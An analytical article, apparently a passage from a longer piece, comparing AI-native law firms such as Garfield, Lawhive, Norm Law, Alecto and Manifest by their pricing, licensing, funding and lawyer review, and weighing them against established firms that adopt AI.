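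Matt Pollins, co-founder of a legal technology company, keeps a directory called the AI Firm Index. It listed 27 firms in March 2026 (Artificial Lawyer, *AI-Native Law Firm Directory Launches*, 2026) and 40 in April (Legal IT Insider, *AI-native law firm index hits 40 listings*). By the time Law360 published *Legal Ops Teams Grapple With Slew Of 'AI Native' Firms*, it listed 50, and Pollins had turned down several applicants that he did not consider AI-native.

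Fifty firms are a tiny part of the market, so Sutton's forecast would require many conventional firms to convert. Pollins suspects that every law firm may eventually call itself AI-native, according to an article about his directory that Practice Source reprinted. If they do, the forecast could come true without much change in how lawyers work.

### What separates an AI-native firm from the rest

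In *Why NewMod, Not AI-First?* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026), Richard Tromans argues that the business model matters more than the tools. He says most large firms now use AI throughout their work, and the new firms differ by charging fixed, lower prices instead of billing for time.

Defining AI-native firms by their pricing would include many immigration firms that have charged flat fees for years. It would also exclude some firms that are usually called AI-native. Covenant, which analyses documents for private investors, charges a fixed fee for its automated review but bills other work by the hour. Pierson Ferdinand, a partnership that uses AI in place of junior lawyers, still bills most clients by the hour, according to *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026).

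Ownership doesn't reliably distinguish AI-native firms from conventional ones either. Private equity also backs conventional firms such as Lawfront, while the founders of Kyra Law, a British AI-native firm, funded it themselves.

Human approval of the work also does little to distinguish AI-native firms from conventional ones. Goodman wrote in *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes* that these firms all use human lawyers to review and approve what the AI produces. Partners at conventional firms review and approve juniors' drafts in the same way.

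The term "AI-native" most closely suggests the share of the work that software does, but clients cannot easily check that share. Whitney Stefko, who runs legal operations at Ford, told Law360 that most of the self-described AI-native companies her team had met were largely people using AI. She added that most flat fees were still based on an hourly calculation.

A client could ask how many hours a lawyer spends on a typical case and how many the same work took without the software. Manifest meets the pricing test and has outside investors, but without those figures it is hard to tell how much Manifest differs from a flat-fee immigration firm with good software.

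### Garfield's small claims

Garfield helps businesses in England recover debts of up to £10,000. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. A customer uploads an invoice and a contract. The software then checks whether the claim is valid and drafts each letter and court document. Garfield charges £2 for a letter and £50 to file a claim, according to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026).

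The firm has angel investors and a team of about 15, including four solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Its software combines a language model with an expert system that follows fixed rules. The expert system has overall control, which Young says greatly reduces the risk of invented material (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). The customer approves every document, and a lawyer checks those the language model helped to write.

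Garfield won its first trial in 2026. Its client, Tamires Camal Taquidir, was a freelance HR consultant who claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists what she used the software to produce:

- the letter before claim, which warns the other side of court action
- the particulars of claim, which set out her case
- a response to the defendant's counterclaim
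- a questionnaire on how the court should manage the case
- four witness statements
- the bundle of documents for the trial

The three-hour hearing took place at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). A junior barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case. The judge later awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Taquidir had spent about £400, according to *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* (Borman, 2026), although it is unclear whether this included Li's fee.

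Some reports exaggerated what the AI did alone. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reported that no lawyer had handled the pre-trial work. But months before the trial, Young told Goodman that he checked all documents before submission, so a lawyer probably read Taquidir's court papers even if the software wrote them.

The win shows that papers drafted by AI can survive scrutiny from an opposing legal team and a judge. It is harder to tell how much the drafting helped, because the court has not published its judgment. Li said the case depended on an oral agreement, so the witnesses and cross-examination may have mattered more.

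One win also doesn't show how often Garfield succeeds, and the firm has not said how many claims failed. It reports that customers have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000. That is roughly £830 per claim started.

Young expects to rely less on human review. He told Goodman that Garfield's automatic checker was 99% correct, and told Thomas that a human reviewer might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". If 600 claims needed five documents each, a checker that was wrong 1% of the time would misjudge about 30 of the 3,000 documents. That may be tolerable when the most a customer can lose is a small debt. Manifest can tolerate fewer mistakes, because a worker can lose their job over an error in a visa case.

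### Lawhive's consumer practice

Lawhive is a British company that handles divorces, property transactions, landlord disputes and similar work for individuals and small businesses. In February 2026, it had about 500 lawyers working through its platform in three regulated firms, two in the UK and one in Arizona (Kahn, 2026, *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm*). Lawhive charges fixed fees, and the SRA regulates it in England (Global Legal Post, *UK New Law start-up Lawhive secures fresh funding for US expansion*).

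For an uncontested divorce, the software does almost everything and a lawyer reviews the filing, while in a complicated dispute the lawyer leads with the software's help. Pierre Proner, the chief executive, told Kahn that lawyers on the platform earn up to 2.8 times what they would in a traditional practice because they can take on far more cases. This is close to Manifest's promise to triple its lawyers' earnings, and it creates the same temptation to review each case faster.

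Lawhive raised $60m that month, mainly to expand in the US, after an earlier round of $40m. It reported annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, of more than $35m. That is about $70,000 for each of the 500 lawyers, so many of them probably do only part of their work through the platform. Manifest also raised $60m two months later but has not published a revenue figure.

### Norm Law's financial clients

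Norm Law serves large institutions, mainly in finance. Norm Ai, a New York company that sells compliance software, launched the firm in November 2025. Norm Ai has raised more than $140m from investors including Blackstone and Bain Capital, and Norm Law has hired 40 lawyers, according to Huber in *A fancy deck and a round of funding*.

A client's legal department emails an assignment to an AI agent, which produces the first version. A senior associate then corrects or approves it, and a partner takes responsibility for the deal. The firm charges by the deal. Its chair, Mike Schmidtberger, told Wooff that the associates are necessary because a firm loses the efficiency of AI if partners have to manage every task.

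Norm Law is a separate partnership that runs on Norm Ai's technology. This structure resembles a lawyer-owned firm paired with a management services company, an arrangement compatible with New York's ban on outside owners of law firms.

In August 2026 the two companies opened a Washington office with four Norm Law partners, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026). Two of the partners, Katelyn Kimber and Lindsey Savage, were new to the firm. Kimber advises private funds, and Savage, who came from Blackstone, handles technology contracts. Norm Ai's founder, John Nay, said the office would bring the company closer to the people who write the rules that its AI agents apply.

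Blackstone, an investor in Norm Ai, is also a customer, which suggests that a demanding institution finds the software useful. Contracts with unconnected clients would be better evidence of demand, because an investor benefits if the company succeeds.

### Alecto's conveyancing

Alecto does conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, and is licensed by the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. Will Rice founded it in September 2025 after running a mortgage lender. *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding* (Rose, 2026) reports that it raised the £15m (about $20m) in November 2026. Alecto says its technology reads documents and chases progress 24 hours a day, while the client's own conveyancer makes the important decisions.

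The firm grew from three staff in January to 85 in November. It reported £6m in annualised revenue within eight months of trading, and said it had worked on more than £1bn of property. But Rose found it made only 23 applications on registered land to HM Land Registry in October, while ONP Solicitors, a large competitor, made 10,396.

If each home cost £300,000, £1bn would be more than 3,000 transactions. Some of the gap may be because the buyer's conveyancer normally makes the application, so many of Alecto's sales would not appear. Purchases still in progress would not appear either. Even so, 23 is so low that Alecto should publish how many transactions it has completed.

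| Firm | Clients and work | Licence | Role of lawyers | Price | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Businesses with unpaid debts of up to £10,000 | SRA | Check AI drafts; a barrister may argue at trial | £2 a letter, £50 to file | Angel investors |
| Lawhive | Consumers and small businesses; family, property and other everyday law | SRA and Arizona ABS | Review routine filings and lead complex cases | Fixed fees | $60m in February 2026, after $40m |
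| Norm Law | Large institutions; funds and technology contracts | Separate partnership, probably owned by lawyers | Associates correct drafts; a partner is responsible | By the deal | Norm Ai has raised over $140m |
| Alecto | Home buyers and sellers | Council for Licensed Conveyancers | Conveyancers make the main decisions | Not in its announcement | £15m in November 2026 |
| Manifest Law | Employers and skilled workers; US visas | Arizona ABS for one entity; IAA registration expected in London | Set strategy, review and sign off | Fixed fees from $3,475 | Manifest OS raised $60m in April 2026 |

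### Why most of them chose routine work

Apart from Norm Law, these firms mostly handle work that follows the same steps each time, which makes it easier to build software once and use it for thousands of clients. Young told Goodman that civil court procedure is largely the same across many kinds of case, so Garfield can use what it builds for debt cases in other cases too.

Low fixed prices also limit how much time a lawyer can spend on each job. General Legal, an American firm, charges $500 for a contract and estimates its profit margin at about 40%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?* (2026). That leaves about $300 for all its costs. If a lawyer costs $150 an hour, the firm can afford about two hours at most, and less once it has paid for software and marketing. An unusual contract could easily take that long.

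LawFairy, a British firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, uses software to analyse visa eligibility, sponsorship and citizenship routes, according to Thomas. Its head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, said many immigration cases depend on objective criteria, which suit software that applies fixed rules. When a case requires judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, the system organises the evidence and flags it for a person.

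LawFairy could become a direct competitor to Manifest in London. Its users can call in a regulated adviser when they want one, whereas Manifest plans to employ advisers from the start. An employer with a simple Skilled Worker application may decide it does not need to pay for an adviser.

The software could treat a difficult case as a simple one. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned Thomas that such systems can miss an exception that their rules do not cover. For example, a worker who once overstayed a visa might receive a confident answer that ignores the overstay. Manifest's advisers would justify their fee if they caught cases like this.

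### Crossing the Atlantic

Lawhive entered the US because of the size of the market. It estimates that American consumers spend $200bn a year on legal services, and that people who cannot afford a lawyer have a trillion dollars of unmet legal need. The second figure is necessarily speculative. An Arizona licence let Lawhive keep its outside investors, and within about a year it was operating in 35 states.

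American companies come to Britain partly because investors can own law firms more easily there. In May 2026 Carta, a US company that makes software for private investment firms, bought the British legal services provider Avantia and launched an AI-first law firm, according to Artificial Lawyer (2026). Carta gained a business that already served asset managers, while Manifest is starting in London with one employee and its American clients.

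The British rules also attract European firms. Lina Law, which opened in Brussels in late 2026, wants to turn its UK technology company into an English law firm. In *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*, Hilborne (2026) reports that co-founder Franck-Victor Laurant said an ABS made this "much easier" than it would be in Belgium. Laurant plans to apply in 2027 for ABS status, which Manifest decided it did not need.

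In the US, Lawhive has to learn each state's divorce rules, much as Manifest has to learn each country's work permit rules. Manifest has one advantage, because a company that moves staff between New York and London needs advice in both places, while someone getting divorced in Texas rarely needs an English lawyer too.

### The case for the established firms

Established firms can buy much the same AI. *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026) reports that Latham & Watkins is developing tools with Harvey for setting up investment funds, and that Kirkland & Ellis has a similar project with the data company Palantir. Kirkland is also putting $500m into its own AI platform, more than eight times what Manifest OS raised in April.

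AI companies have good reason to keep supplying these firms. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, denied plans to start a law firm, arguing that the company had a bigger market in helping every firm use AI. OpenAI is working with Latham, Ropes & Gray and Sullivan & Cromwell, according to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026). Some new firms use the same suppliers. Three Points Law, founded by two former Mishcon de Reya lawyers, relies heavily on Harvey's competitor Legora.

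The established firms also have the clients. Matt Wheatley of Priori Legal, which helps companies manage their outside lawyers, told Law360 that he saw little adoption of AI-native firms among the 500 largest American companies. He said that lawyers avoid risk and that the new firms do not yet have the brand or credibility.

AI-native firms have responded by hiring people whom clients already trust. Schmidtberger chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of America's largest law firms, before joining Norm Law. Peacock (2026) reports in *‘The death of the billable hour’* that Wim Dejonghe, the former head of Allen & Overy, co-founded the AI-native firm Falcon. Manifest's appointments of Jeff Joseph and Sophy King fit this pattern.

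Well-known firms also make mistakes with AI. Sullivan & Cromwell told an American bankruptcy court in 2026 that one of its filings contained several AI errors. According to Slaughter and May (2026), the British firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* by relying on AI search results, and then reported itself to the SRA. But a large firm can usually survive such an error more easily than a startup, because clients can also judge it by years of other work.

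### Who passes on the savings

The best reply to the established firms is that partners who bill by the hour have little reason to pass the savings from AI on to clients, while a fixed-fee competitor can charge less and still make a profit.

*AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) describes a startup that needed to complete a £1.5m fundraising by the end of the month. Other firms quoted £30,000 and eight weeks, while Kyra Law quoted £10,000 and said it could meet the deadline. The story comes from Kyra's co-founder, who presumably picked a flattering case. Kyra also operates without a regulator's licence, so its costs may be lower for reasons other than AI.

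Large clients can sometimes force prices down without changing firms. Stefko said most corporate legal departments can already get a price per project from their usual lawyers. Hourly firms can also compete by charging lower rates. Pierson Ferdinand charges less than its large rivals, and its founder says this is why most clients are content to pay by the hour. The reply is therefore strongest for small companies, which have little power to negotiate.

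It also helps Manifest less than it helps Kyra, because many immigration firms already charge fixed fees.

### Early retreats

Lawhive began by selling automation software to small law firms, but had to abandon that business because many would not buy it. Proner told Kahn that lawyers, even at firms that charged fixed fees, worried they would struggle to justify their fees if they spent less time on a case.

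Proner's account supports Manifest's refusal to sell its software better than Dan Mishin's own argument, which was mainly about hourly billing, because it suggests that flat-fee immigration firms might also have been poor customers. Another possible explanation is that small firms simply disliked an early product.

Norm Law wants to build a full-service AI-native firm but declined to tell Huber how it would expand beyond its niche. Kent Zimmermann, who advises law firms on strategy, doubts that AI-native firms will replace full-service ones. He expects them to do best in routine work and recommends judging them by their revenue, how many clients they keep and whether their work has held up against an opponent.

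Zimmermann also expects AI-native firms to consolidate over the next decade, and thinks some conventional firms may partner with or buy them. Mishcon de Reya, an established London firm, invested in Alecto's November round.
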